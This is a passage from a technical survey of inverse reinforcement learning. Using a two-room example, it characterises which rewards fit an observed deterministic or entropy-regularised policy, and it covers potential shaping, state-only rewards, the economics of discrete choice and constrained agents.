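- Some finite number of rewards is enough if and only if no unacceptable policy's frequencies equal a weighted average of the acceptable policies' frequencies.

The condition for one reward fails when the acceptable policies are "stay in both rooms" and "switch in both rooms". Suppose the agent starts in each room with equal probability. A group of agents in which 95% always stay and 5% always switch has average frequencies of 4.75 for staying in each room and 0.25 for switching in each room. A group divided equally between the two unacceptable policies, which stay in one room and switch in the other, has the same averages. Any reward therefore gives both groups the same average return, so it cannot give both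 acceptable policies returns above a minimum and both unacceptable ones returns below it.

The equality also means that if three of the four policies have the same return, so does the fourth. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* reports the same finding for a two-state environment.

Two rewards solve the problem. One gives −1 for staying in Left, the other gives −1 for staying in Right, and a policy must total at least −5 on each. "Stay in both rooms" scores −5 on both, and "switch in both rooms" scores 0 on both, so both policies pass. Each of the other two policies fails because it scores −9.5 on one of the rewards. Miura proves that for deterministic policies, finitely many rewards are always enough, provided no acceptable policy has the same visit frequencies as an unacceptable one. This holds because a deterministic policy is at a corner of the polytope of visit frequencies,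 and a corner is never an average of other points in the polytope.

Meeting a minimum is easier than being optimal, so these conditions do not replace Skalse and Abate's. They also no longer describe an agent that maximises one sum of rewards.

### Adding information to the state

Bowling and colleagues reply to both of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. They start from preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and compare policies by the histories they produce. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same histories, so on this account nobody can prefer one to the other.

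Their answer to the other counterexample uses a theorem about when a stationary reward can represent preferences over histories. The preferences must satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility function u whose expected value matches the preferences. They must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which amounts to

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

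for any step t and any two continuations A and B. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse it.

The agent that should always stay or always switch violates this axiom. In Right, it should switch if it has just switched from Left, and stay if it has just stayed. The previous step therefore reverses the preference between the same two actions in the same room.

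Including the previous step in the state solves this, as it does for strict alternation. Bowling and colleagues credit this construction to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). In the two-room world, let the state be the current room and the previous action, and let the reward be 1 for repeating that action and 0 for changing it, with 1 for any first action. Always staying and always switching both earn 10. If the agent starts in each room with equal probability, the policies that stay in one room and switch in the other earn 9.55, because in half of the runs they change action once, which lowers their return by 0.9.

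Optimality is still decided state by state in the enlarged world. Both first actions are optimal in both rooms, so an agent that always stays after starting in Left and always switches after starting in Right also earns 10. That agent's policy is not one of the four defined on rooms alone, and the observer may not have wanted to make it optimal.

The two groups' theorems are compatible because Abel and colleagues deliberately hold the set of states fixed, while Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to enlarge it. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the entire history, because each step's reward can then be defined as the change in utility it brings. Computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past. An observer who treats every history as its own state can make any deterministic behaviour the only optimal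 one by rewarding the observed action, but this reward needs a separate entry for every history.

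## Finding every reward that fits a deterministic policy

The reward for the observed action belongs to a much larger set. For a deterministic policy π in a known environment, one formula gives every reward on states and actions that makes π optimal:

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ · Σ P(s'|s,a) · v(s') − g(s,a), summed over s'.

Here v assigns any number to each state, and g is a penalty that is zero for the observed action in each state and zero or more for every other action. Every such pair of v and g gives a reward that fits the policy, and each reward that fits comes from exactly one pair.

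### Deriving the formula

Suppose π is optimal under a reward r. Let v be the value function of π, and let g(s,a) = v(s) − Q^π(s,a) be the loss from taking action a once in state s and then following π. Replacing Q^π(s,a) with v(s) − g(s,a) in the definition of the action value and solving for r(s,a) gives the formula. The loss is zero for the action π takes, and it cannot be negative for any other action because π would then not be optimal.

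For the other direction, choose any v and any permitted g, and let an agent follow any policy, with or without memory. On average, the v terms contribute v(s₀) − γ·v(s₁) on the first step, γ·v(s₁) − γ²·v(s₂) on the next, and so on. Everything after v(s₀) cancels, so the expected return from s₀ is

v(s₀) − E[ g(s₀,a₀) + γ·g(s₁,a₁) + γ²·g(s₂,a₂) + … ].

The agent's policy affects only the penalties. Since π never incurs a penalty, it is optimal. If every action that π does not choose has a positive penalty, π is the only optimal policy.

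Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) proved this result in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. They point out that the policy determines where g must be zero, and the environment enters only through the v terms.

### The best-paid action may be one the agent never takes

In the two-room world, suppose the policy is "switch in Left, stay in Right". Let v(Left) = 0 and v(Right) = 5, and let each of the two unobserved actions have a penalty of 1.

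| Action | v(s) | −0.9 · v(s') | −g(s,a) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in Left (observed) | 0 | −4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Stay in Left | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay in Right (observed) | 5 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch in Right | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

The policy is the only optimal one, even though the agent never takes the action with the highest reward and, in Left, always takes the one with the lowest. An agent that switches in Right gets a reward of 4 but lands in Left, where it gets −1 for each step it stays and −4.5 when it leaves. If it returns at once and then stays in Right, its discounted total is 4 − 0.9 · 4.5 + 0.81 · 5 = 4, compared with 5 for never leaving Right.

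The rewards from the previous section have the same form:

| Reward | v(Left) | v(Right) | g for staying in Left | g for switching in Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every action | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for the observed action | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for being in Right | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The reward worked out above | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

An observer can also use the formula to test a proposed reward, by computing the observed policy's values under it and checking that no penalty is negative. For this policy, the test comes down to two inequalities:

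r(Left, stay) ≤ 0.1 · r(Left, switch) + 0.9 · r(Right, stay),

r(Right, switch) ≤ 1.9 · r(Right, stay) − 0.9 · r(Left, switch).

Any four numbers that satisfy both are a fitting reward.

### How much freedom remains

With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n·k numbers. The function v has n free numbers and g has n·(k − 1), for the same total of n·k. In the two-room world, v and g have two each. Observing the policy therefore only rules out negative penalties, and doesn't determine a single reward or even an equation between rewards.

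Observing the policy still rules out many rewards. Every reward makes some deterministic policy optimal, and exact ties are rare, so almost every reward has exactly one optimal policy. If the four rewards in the two-room world are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, "switch in Left, stay in Right" is optimal about 34% of the time, and so is "stay in Left, switch in Right". "Switch in both rooms" is optimal about 30% of the time and "stay in both rooms" only about 2%. Staying in both rooms is rarely best because one room usually has a higher reward for staying, and a patient agent loses little by moving there. With twenty states and two actions, there are over a million deterministic policies, so the average probability that a given one is optimal is less than one in a million.

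Metelli and colleagues note that seeing an agent take an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the others are. A penalty of 0.001 for the other actions therefore fits the observation as well as a penalty of 1,000.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) raises the practical objection that no algorithm can output all the fitting rewards, because there are infinitely many, and concludes that the set is only a theoretical tool. This seems too harsh for small environments, where a computer can test any proposed reward and generate as many fitting ones as the observer wants. The objection is stronger in a large environment, because the formula needs a value for every state and the test requires knowing what the agent would do in each one.

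### Optimality-preserving transformations

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from a reward and ask which changes to it preserve the set of optimal policies. They call such a change an optimality-preserving transformation. A new reward r₂ qualifies if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

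r₂(s,a) + γ · E[Ψ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. Calling Ψ "v" and the gap between the two sides "g" turns this into the formula above, except that g must now be positive for every action that was not optimal.

The stricter rule follows from the assumption by Skalse and colleagues that the observed policy takes every optimal action with nonzero probability, so an action the agent never takes must be worse. Metelli and colleagues allow the agent to never take an action that is just as good as the one it chooses. A constant reward therefore fits "switch in Left, stay in Right" under the looser rule but not under the stricter one.

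Skalse and colleagues also consider an observer who sees only the states an optimal agent visits. If the agent starts in Right and never leaves, only the penalty for staying in Right has to be zero. In Left, v becomes an upper limit on what the agent could earn there. This explains the earlier result that the reward x for staying in Left can be at most 1.11 when staying in Right pays 1 and switching pays 0. With v(Right) = 10, switching in Right can pay 0 only if v(Left) is at most 10/0.9 = 11.11, and x can be at most a tenth of v(Left).

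The ceiling on x depends on the reward for switching in Right. For example, x can be 100 if that reward is −890 or lower. In general, according to Skalse and colleagues, rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, but the rewards for actions leading there may have to compensate.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping adds v(s) − γ·E[v(s')] to a reward, for some function v of the state. By the cancellation shown above, this raises the return from each state s by v(s) under every policy. It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies from any given start, including which ones are optimal.

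Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) made the result well known in reinforcement learning, where designers use shaping to speed up learning without changing the task. The added reward can be written for single transitions as v(s) − γ·v(s'), which does not involve the transition probabilities, so it preserves optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any change other than shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number may alter the optimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of course notes, traces the idea of shaping to B. F. Skinner's 1938 work on training animals and credits Porteus with a similar theorem in 1975.

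In these terms, every fitting reward is a shaped version of −g, the reward that gives 0 for observed actions and a penalty for the rest. The reward worked out above and the reward for the observed action have the same penalties, so they differ only by shaping. The reward for being in Right has penalties of 0.9 instead of 1. It equals 0.9 times the reward for the observed action, plus shaping with v(Left) = 0 and v(Right) = 1, so these two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

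In a fixed environment, the observer can also change the penalties separately, which shaping cannot do. Suppose the penalty for switching in Right rises from 1 to 100 while the penalty for staying in Left remains 1. "Switch in Left, stay in Right" is still the only optimal policy, but the ranking of the other policies changes. Starting from Left, "stay in both rooms" still loses 10 in penalties, while the loss for "switch in both rooms" rises from 4.74 to 474. The observed policy does not show which ranking is right.

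### Rewards that depend only on the state

Much of the early work considered only rewards that depend on the state alone, which prevents an observer from rewarding the observed actions directly. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gives the condition such a reward must meet for the observed policy to be optimal.

Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for state s contains the next-state probabilities under the observed action, and let P_a be the corresponding matrix for action a. The recursion for the policy's values is V = R + γ·P_π·V, so

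V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the rest from the Bellman equation. All actions in a state now earn the same immediate reward, so the observed action is best if it leads to the highest average value at the next step. This means P_π·V ≥ P_a·V in every state, and substituting for V gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

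The policy is optimal if and only if this holds, with one inequality for each state and action. For "switch in Left, stay in Right", the values are V(Left) = R(Left) + 9·R(Right) and V(Right) = 10·R(Right). In both rooms the observed action leads to Right and the other leads to Left, so both inequalities require V(Right) ≥ V(Left). Subtracting the two values shows that this holds exactly when

R(Right) ≥ R(Left).

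The condition doesn't determine how much greater the reward for Right is than the reward for Left. Some of the rewards it allows differ only in their units. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to a state-only reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes the optimal policies in any environment. They therefore rescale every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. After rescaling, only two rewards fit the example: 1 for Right and 0 for Left, or 0 for both.

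With more than two rooms, the rewards that fit the policy can differ by more than a choice of units. Suppose there is a third room, the agent can move from any room to any other, and it always goes to Right and stays there. The condition now requires only that neither of the other rooms has a higher reward than Right. If we set the reward for Right to 1 and the lowest reward to 0, the remaining room can have any reward from 0 to 1. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity "experimental", because observing the agent in other environments can reduce it, and they call the choice of units "representational".

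The general formula shows why state-only rewards are so restrictive. If all actions in a state earn the same reward, the choice of v determines every penalty:

g(s,a) = γ · (average v after the observed action − average v after action a).

With twenty states and two actions, the observer has only twenty numbers to choose, and they have to satisfy twenty inequalities.

### Where state-only rewards fail

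For "stay in both rooms", the condition requires each room's reward to be at least as large as the other's, so only a constant reward fits. The same is true of "switch in both rooms", whose inequalities also point in opposite directions. A state-only reward can therefore explain these two of the four deterministic policies only if the agent is indifferent between the rooms. If constant rewards are excluded, observing either policy would refute the assumption that reward depends only on the state.

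A standard result on linear inequalities, Gordan's theorem, shows when a state-only reward can make a policy the only optimal one. Each inequality in Ng and Russell's condition multiplies R by a row of numbers. Exactly one of the following is true:

- Some reward R satisfies every inequality strictly.
- Some weights on the rows, none negative and not all zero, make the weighted rows add up to zero.

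The factor (I − γP_π)^(-1) is invertible, so removing it does not affect whether the weighted rows add up to zero, and the test does not depend on the discount factor. The remaining rows are differences between next-state probabilities, so a strict solution is impossible exactly when some weighted combination of departures from the policy leaves the total probability of each next state unchanged. Under "stay in both rooms", the departures are switching in Left and switching in Right. With equal weights, the first moves probability from Left to Right and the second moves the same amount back, so no strict solution exists. Under "switch in Left, stay in Right", both departures move probability from Right to Left, so they cannot cancel and a strict solution exists.

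*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives the same criterion geometrically. If each row is a point, a strict solution exists if some plane through the origin has all the points strictly on one side. The paper calls a problem β-strictly separable if some reward whose absolute values add up to 1 satisfies every inequality by at least β > 0. In the two-room example, both rows are (−1, 1), and a reward of 1 for Right achieves β = 1.

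The margin matters when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio fit the smallest reward that satisfies the estimated inequalities by a margin of 1. They show that this reward also satisfies the true inequalities if no entry in the rows is off by more than β/2. The number of observations their guarantee requires grows as 1/β² as β approaches 0. Amin and Singh's proof shows that a constant reward always satisfies every inequality with equality, so the case Komanduru and Honorio describe in which only the zero reward fits cannot occur.

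Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can even reverse a conclusion about a state-only reward. Suppose an agent acts once, choosing an action that leads to Right with probability 0.501 and to Left otherwise. The alternative leads to each room with probability 0.5. The agent's choice is optimal only if the reward in Right is at least as high as the reward in Left. An observer who estimates the 0.501 as 0.499 concludes that the reward in Left is at least as high as the reward in Right. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) gives an example of this kind, in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities moves the set of fitting rewards by a fixed distance.

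Rewards on states and actions are more stable because the observer can keep v and g and recompute the reward with the estimated probabilities. In the worked example, if the observer believes that switching in Left succeeds only 98% of the time, the reward for switching there changes from −4.5 to −4.41. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Metelli and colleagues prove that if the reward may vary from step to step, small errors in the probabilities cause only small changes in the whole set of rewards. If the reward must be stationary, the set can change abruptly even in these tasks.

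### The polytope of visit frequencies

The set of fitting rewards also has a geometric description, based on the polytope of discounted visit frequencies. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, define this polytope by one flow equation per state, the equation for d(s') given earlier, and the requirement that no frequency be negative. If the agent starts in each room with equal probability, the deterministic policies have these frequencies:

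| Policy | Stay in Left | Switch in Left | Stay in Right | Switch in Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in Left, stay in Right | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Stay in both rooms | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Switch in both rooms | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay in Left, switch in Right | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The four frequencies satisfy two flow equations, so the polytope is a flat, four-sided figure. With the frequency of staying in Left on the horizontal axis and the frequency of staying in Right on the vertical axis, its corners are (0, 9.5), (5, 5), (0, 0) and (9.5, 0), in the order of the table.

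*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a short proof that the corners are exactly the deterministic policies. If a deterministic policy's frequencies were an average of two other sets of frequencies, neither set could include an action that the policy never takes. Both sets would therefore come from the same actions as the policy's, and so would equal the policy's frequencies. Conversely, for any corner there is a reward that is highest only at that corner. By the existence theorem, some deterministic policy is optimal for that reward, so the corner must belong to that policy.

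Several policies can share a corner if they differ only in states the agent never reaches, as *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) notes for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the agent always starts in Right, "stay in both rooms" and "switch in Left, stay in Right" share a corner, and the figure becomes a triangle. The picture also depends on plotting frequencies, since deterministic policies need not be corners in a plot of the policies' values, according to *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022).

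Expected return is linear in the frequencies, so a reward acts like a tilt of the figure, and the optimal policies are at its highest points. Under the reward worked out earlier, the four corners have returns of 2.5, −2.5, −2.5 and −7.5. A reward fits a deterministic policy if it tilts the figure so that no corner is higher than the policy's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) identifies the set of fitting rewards as the normal cone at that corner. The sum of two fitting rewards, or a positive multiple of one, therefore also fits.

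Shaping raises or lowers the whole figure without tilting it. The penalties set how steeply the return falls along the two edges from the corner "switch in Left, stay in Right". The return falls by 5 times the penalty for staying in Left along the edge to "stay in both rooms", and by 5 times the penalty for switching in Right along the edge to "switch in both rooms". If the return rises along neither edge, it cannot be higher anywhere else in the figure, so two inequalities, one for each edge, are enough to test a reward.

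## Finding every reward that fits a random policy: the maximum-entropy result

Suppose the agent in the two-room world switches with probability 0.8 in Left and stays with probability 0.9 in Right. It usually moves to Right and stays there, but in each room it sometimes takes the other action.

Because the agent uses both actions in both rooms, ordinary optimality can explain its policy only by indifference. Every penalty g(s,a) in the previous section's formula must therefore be zero, which leaves

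r(s,a) = v(s) − γ·E[v(s')],

where E[v(s')] is the average of v over next states. This is the zero reward after potential shaping, and it makes every policy optimal. The same rewards fit every random policy, so an observer would infer the same thing from a fair coin-tosser as from this agent. The observed frequencies have no influence on the answer.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most policies researchers estimate from data randomise between actions. To learn about the reward from how often the agent takes each action, the observer needs a model of behaviour in which those frequencies depend on the reward.

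### Entropy and soft-optimal policies

The most common such model is an agent that values the randomness of its own choices. The entropy of a policy in state s measures this randomness:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s), summed over actions a,

with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and with k actions it is highest, at log k, when all are equally likely. A fair coin has entropy 0.693. The agent above has entropy 0.500 in Left and 0.325 in Right.

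A soft-optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus weighted entropy,

E[ Σ γ^t · ( r(s_t,a_t) + λ·H(π(·|s_t)) ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The weight λ > 0 is the amount of reward that one unit of entropy is worth to the agent.

A single decision shows what this objective does. Suppose action a is worth x(a), counting everything that follows it, and the agent chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)·x(a) + λ·H(q). Define

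m = λ · log Σ exp(x(b)/λ), summed over actions b, and p(a) = exp((x(a) − m)/λ).

The numbers p(a) are positive and add up to 1. Since x(a) = m + λ·log p(a), the agent's objective equals

m − λ · Σ q(a) · log( q(a)/p(a) ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative and is zero only if q = p. The agent's single best choice is therefore p, which is worth m. The softmax function turns the values x into the probabilities p. The quantity m is a smoothed maximum between the largest x(a) and that number plus λ·log k.

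Over many steps, the smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one in the Bellman equation. The soft Bellman equation is

V(s) = λ · log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')],

and the soft-optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ ).

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that this equation has exactly one solution. Changing each entry in a list by at most d changes the list's smoothed maximum by at most d, so the contraction argument for the ordinary Bellman equation also works here.

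Take the reward of 1 for each step in Right and 0 for each step in Left. The same two rooms are within reach from either room, so V(Right) exceeds V(Left) by exactly the reward of 1. The action that leads to Right is therefore worth 0.9 more than the action that leads to Left, and the agent chooses it with odds of exp(0.9/λ) to 1:

| λ | Probability of the action that leads to Right | Value from Left, including entropy |
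|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 73.9 |

As λ falls towards zero, the behaviour and the values approach those of an ordinary optimal agent, whose value from Left is 9. When λ is above zero, the size of the reward affects behaviour. At λ = 1, doubling the reward for Right raises the probability of choosing Right from 0.71 to 0.86, whereas multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes what an ordinary optimal agent does.

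### The theorem and its proof

Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a random policy. Fix an environment, a weight λ > 0, a random policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s')].

The proof can follow the one for deterministic policies. Let an agent with this reward follow any policy at all, with or without memory, and let q_t(a) be the probability with which it takes action a at step t, given its history. On average, the reward and weighted entropy at step t add up to

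λ·log π(a_t|s_t) − λ·log q_t(a_t) + v(s_t) − γ·v(s_{t+1}).

When these terms are discounted and added up, the v terms cancel except for v(s₀). The agent's total from s₀ is therefore

v(s₀) − λ · E[ D₀ + γ·D₁ + γ²·D₂ + … ],

where D_t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q_t from π(·|s_t). The total cannot exceed v(s₀), and the agent reaches v(s₀) from every starting state only if it always chooses with the probabilities in π. So π is the only soft-optimal policy, and its value function is v.

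It remains to show that no other reward fits. Suppose π is soft-optimal under some reward r, with value function v. Taking logarithms in the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives

λ·log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s')] − v(s),

and solving for r gives the formula in the theorem.

Cao and colleagues instead substitute the formula into the soft Bellman equation and consider the gap between the equation's solution and v. They use Jensen's inequality to show that the gap's smallest value is at least zero and its largest value is at most zero, so the gap is zero everywhere.

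The expression for the agent's total also gives the exact amount by which any other policy falls short. In the example with λ = 1, a coin-tosser has a divergence of 0.223 from the observed policy in Left and 0.511 in Right. Starting from Left, its total is lower than the observed policy's by 0.223 + 9 · 0.367 = 3.53, where 0.367 is the average of the two divergences. This shortfall does not depend on v, so it is the same under every fitting reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding identity for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the shortfall is λ times the divergence between the two policies' probabilities for whole sequences of states and actions.

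### Two rewards with opposite preferences

The table shows two of the rewards that fit the policy from the start of this section when λ = 1. One comes from setting v to zero in both rooms, and the other from setting v(Left) = 0 and v(Right) = 5.

| Action | Probability | log π | Reward if v = 0 | Reward if v(Right) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in Left | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.223 | −4.723 |
| Stay in Left | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
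| Stay in Right | 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.105 | 0.395 |
| Switch in Right | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 | 2.697 |

With v = 0, the more common action in each room has the higher reward, but with v(Right) = 5 it has the lower reward. The highest reward in the last column is for switching in Right, which the agent does only one time in ten.

The value of the next room accounts for the difference. When v(Right) = 5, switching in Left has a reward of −4.723 and leads to a room worth 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 after discounting, so its action value is −4.723 + 4.5 = −0.223. Staying in Left has an action value of −1.609. Both action values are the same as when v = 0, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities of 0.8 for switching and 0.2 for staying. In Right, the action values are 4.895 for staying and 2.697 for switching. Both are 5 higher than when v = 0, but adding the same number to every action value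 in a room does not change the probabilities.

The order of the rewards in Left reverses once v(Right) exceeds v(Left) by more than 1.54, and the order in Right reverses once the difference is more than 2.44. An observer can't infer this difference from the agent's behaviour, but one who knew it would know the reward up to an added constant.

Setting v = 0 gives the reward λ·log π(a|s), which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the "myopic" reward. Like the reward for the observed action in the deterministic case, it only restates the policy and requires no planning.

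### What the observed probabilities determine

A reward on n states and k actions has n·k numbers, but a policy has only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Cao and colleagues conclude that n numbers remain free, the values v(s), one for each state.

In the two-room world, two of the four numbers remain free. For "switch in Left, stay in Right", optimality required two inequalities between the rewards. For the random policy, soft-optimality with λ = 1 requires two equations:

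r(Left, stay) = 0.1 · r(Left, switch) + 0.9 · r(Right, stay) − 1.492,

r(Right, switch) = 1.9 · r(Right, stay) − 0.9 · r(Left, switch) − 2.303.

The rewards that satisfy the equations form a plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards, whereas those that satisfy the inequalities fill a solid region. A reward drawn at random satisfied the inequalities about 34% of the time, but it satisfies the equations with probability zero.

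The soft-optimal formula is an improvement because it has −λ·log π(a|s) in place of the freely chosen penalty g(s,a), and the observer can calculate this term from the record.

As a result, any two rewards that fit a random policy differ only by potential shaping, so they rank all policies the same way. The rewards that fit the coin-tosser are the constant rewards and their shaped versions. Under all of them, an agent that values entropy strictly prefers the coin toss, which explains the behaviour better than indifference does.

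Cao and colleagues illustrate the remaining freedom in the reward with a numerical experiment. They generated a random environment with ten states and five actions, set λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, and computed the soft-optimal policy for a random reward. They then searched for a reward and a value function that reproduced this policy, starting from six random initial guesses. The search used the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. It reproduced the policy almost perfectly, with errors of around one in ten thousand, but did not recover the true reward. This is what the theorem predicts, because the policy places only 40 independent constraints on the reward's 50 numbers.

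Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can remove the freedom to choose v, or leave no reward that fits the policy. The difference between a room's two action values must then come entirely from where the actions lead. In the example, v(Right) − v(Left) would have to equal 1.54 to explain the agent's behaviour in Left and 2.44 to explain its behaviour in Right, so no state-only reward fits. If the agent headed for Right with probability 0.8 from both rooms, a state-only reward would fit, and it would have to be exactly 1.54 higher in Right than in Left. Under ordinary optimality, the observer could conclude only that the reward in Right was at least as high as in Left. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for a state-only reward to fit, a system of linear equations in v that usually has more equations than unknowns.

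### Deterministic policies as a limit

The theorem requires every action to have positive probability. If the agent never takes some action, log π(a|s) is minus infinity for that action. No finite reward makes a soft-optimal agent give an action zero probability.

Zeros also occur in records of agents that randomise. If the agent never stays in Left during 40 visits, the estimated probability is zero and the estimated reward with v = 0 is minus infinity. But an agent that stayed with probability 0.07 would produce such a record about one time in twenty, and the reward computed from that probability is −2.7. The observer has to impose a lower limit on the probabilities or collect more data. The identification analysis in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids the problem by requiring positive probabilities and bounded logarithms.

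A deterministic policy can still be a limit of soft-optimal ones. If each unobserved action has probability exp(−g/λ) for some fixed g > 0, then as λ shrinks towards zero, the probability vanishes but λ·log π(a|s) stays at −g. In the limit, the theorem's formula becomes the formula for deterministic policies, with g as the penalty.

When λ is small, the penalty therefore depends on how rare the action is. At λ = 0.1, an action with a penalty of 1 has a probability of about one in 22,000, and an action with a penalty of 2 has a probability of about one in 485 million. A record of a thousand steps would probably contain neither. So when the agent is nearly deterministic, the theorem's precision depends on events the observer will almost never see.

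### The same result in economics

Economists reached this result through a different account of why choices look random. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent receives r(s,a) plus a random bonus or penalty for each action, called a preference shock. The agent sees the shocks before it acts and takes the best action without randomising. The observer does not see the shocks, so the agent's choices in the same recorded state seem random.

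Daniel McFadden developed the static version of this model in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequential decisions in 1987. If the shocks are independent across actions and time and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, then the probability of each action is exactly the softmax of the action values, with the scale of the shocks in place of λ.

The hidden shocks contribute the same amount as the entropy term. If the shocks have mean zero and scale 1, an action that the agent chooses with probability p has an average shock of −log p when it is chosen. In Left, this is 0.223 for switching and 1.609 for staying, because an agent that usually switches needs an unusually large shock to stay. The overall average is 0.8 · 0.223 + 0.2 · 1.609 = 0.500, the entropy of the policy in Left.

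Kang proves that the two models give the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions, so they cannot be distinguished by observing behaviour. The models still differ as descriptions of the agent. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their choices. They mention a 2015 model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information about the options, but note that this model covers only a single decision.

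The theorem has a close counterpart in this literature. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to recover differences in action values from choice probabilities. With Gumbel shocks of scale 1,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s).

In Left, switching is worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 more than staying. We cannot tell from the differences how much of this comes from the immediate reward and how much from later ones. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller, Rust (1994), and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with showing that behaviour does not identify the reward. Kang says that Magnac and Thesmar also proved that two rewards with the same choice probabilities can differ only by what is called potential shaping in reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues later gave the result for agents that value entropy.

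Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, often at zero. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine. If the anchor action in state s is b, setting r(s,b) = 0 in the theorem gives

v(s) = −λ·log π(b|s) + γ·E[v(s')], with the average taken after action b.

This has one solution for v, so it selects one reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats anchor actions as a special case of fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state.

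Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, because it does not restrict which behaviour the model can reproduce. But it has a large effect on the rewards. If staying has a reward of zero in both rooms of the example, switching has a reward of 14.92 in Left and −15.73 in Right. If switching has a reward of zero instead, staying has a reward of −0.40 in Left and 1.21 in Right. Neither set of numbers measures what the agent gains from an action unless the observer has independent evidence that the anchor action's reward is zero.

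### Constraints

The theorem assumes the agent can choose any policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that must keep certain expected quantities below a limit, such as the share of time they spend in a dangerous area.

Their example has one state and two actions, A with reward 0 and B with reward 2. With λ = 1, an unconstrained agent chooses B with probability 0.88. If a safety rule limits B to 75% of choices, the agent chooses B exactly 75% of the time. An observer unaware of the rule applies the theorem and infers that B's reward is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 higher than A's, when the true difference is 2. If someone removed the rule, this observer would expect the agent to keep choosing B 75% of the time.

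An observer who knows about the rule avoids this mistake but learns less than the theorem implies. Any difference of 1.10 or more produces the same behaviour, because an agent with a stronger preference for B reaches the same limit. The observation therefore again gives only an inequality, that the difference is at least 1.10.

In general, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the fitting rewards are

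r(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s')] + Σ ξ_i · c_i(s,a), summed over the active constraints i.

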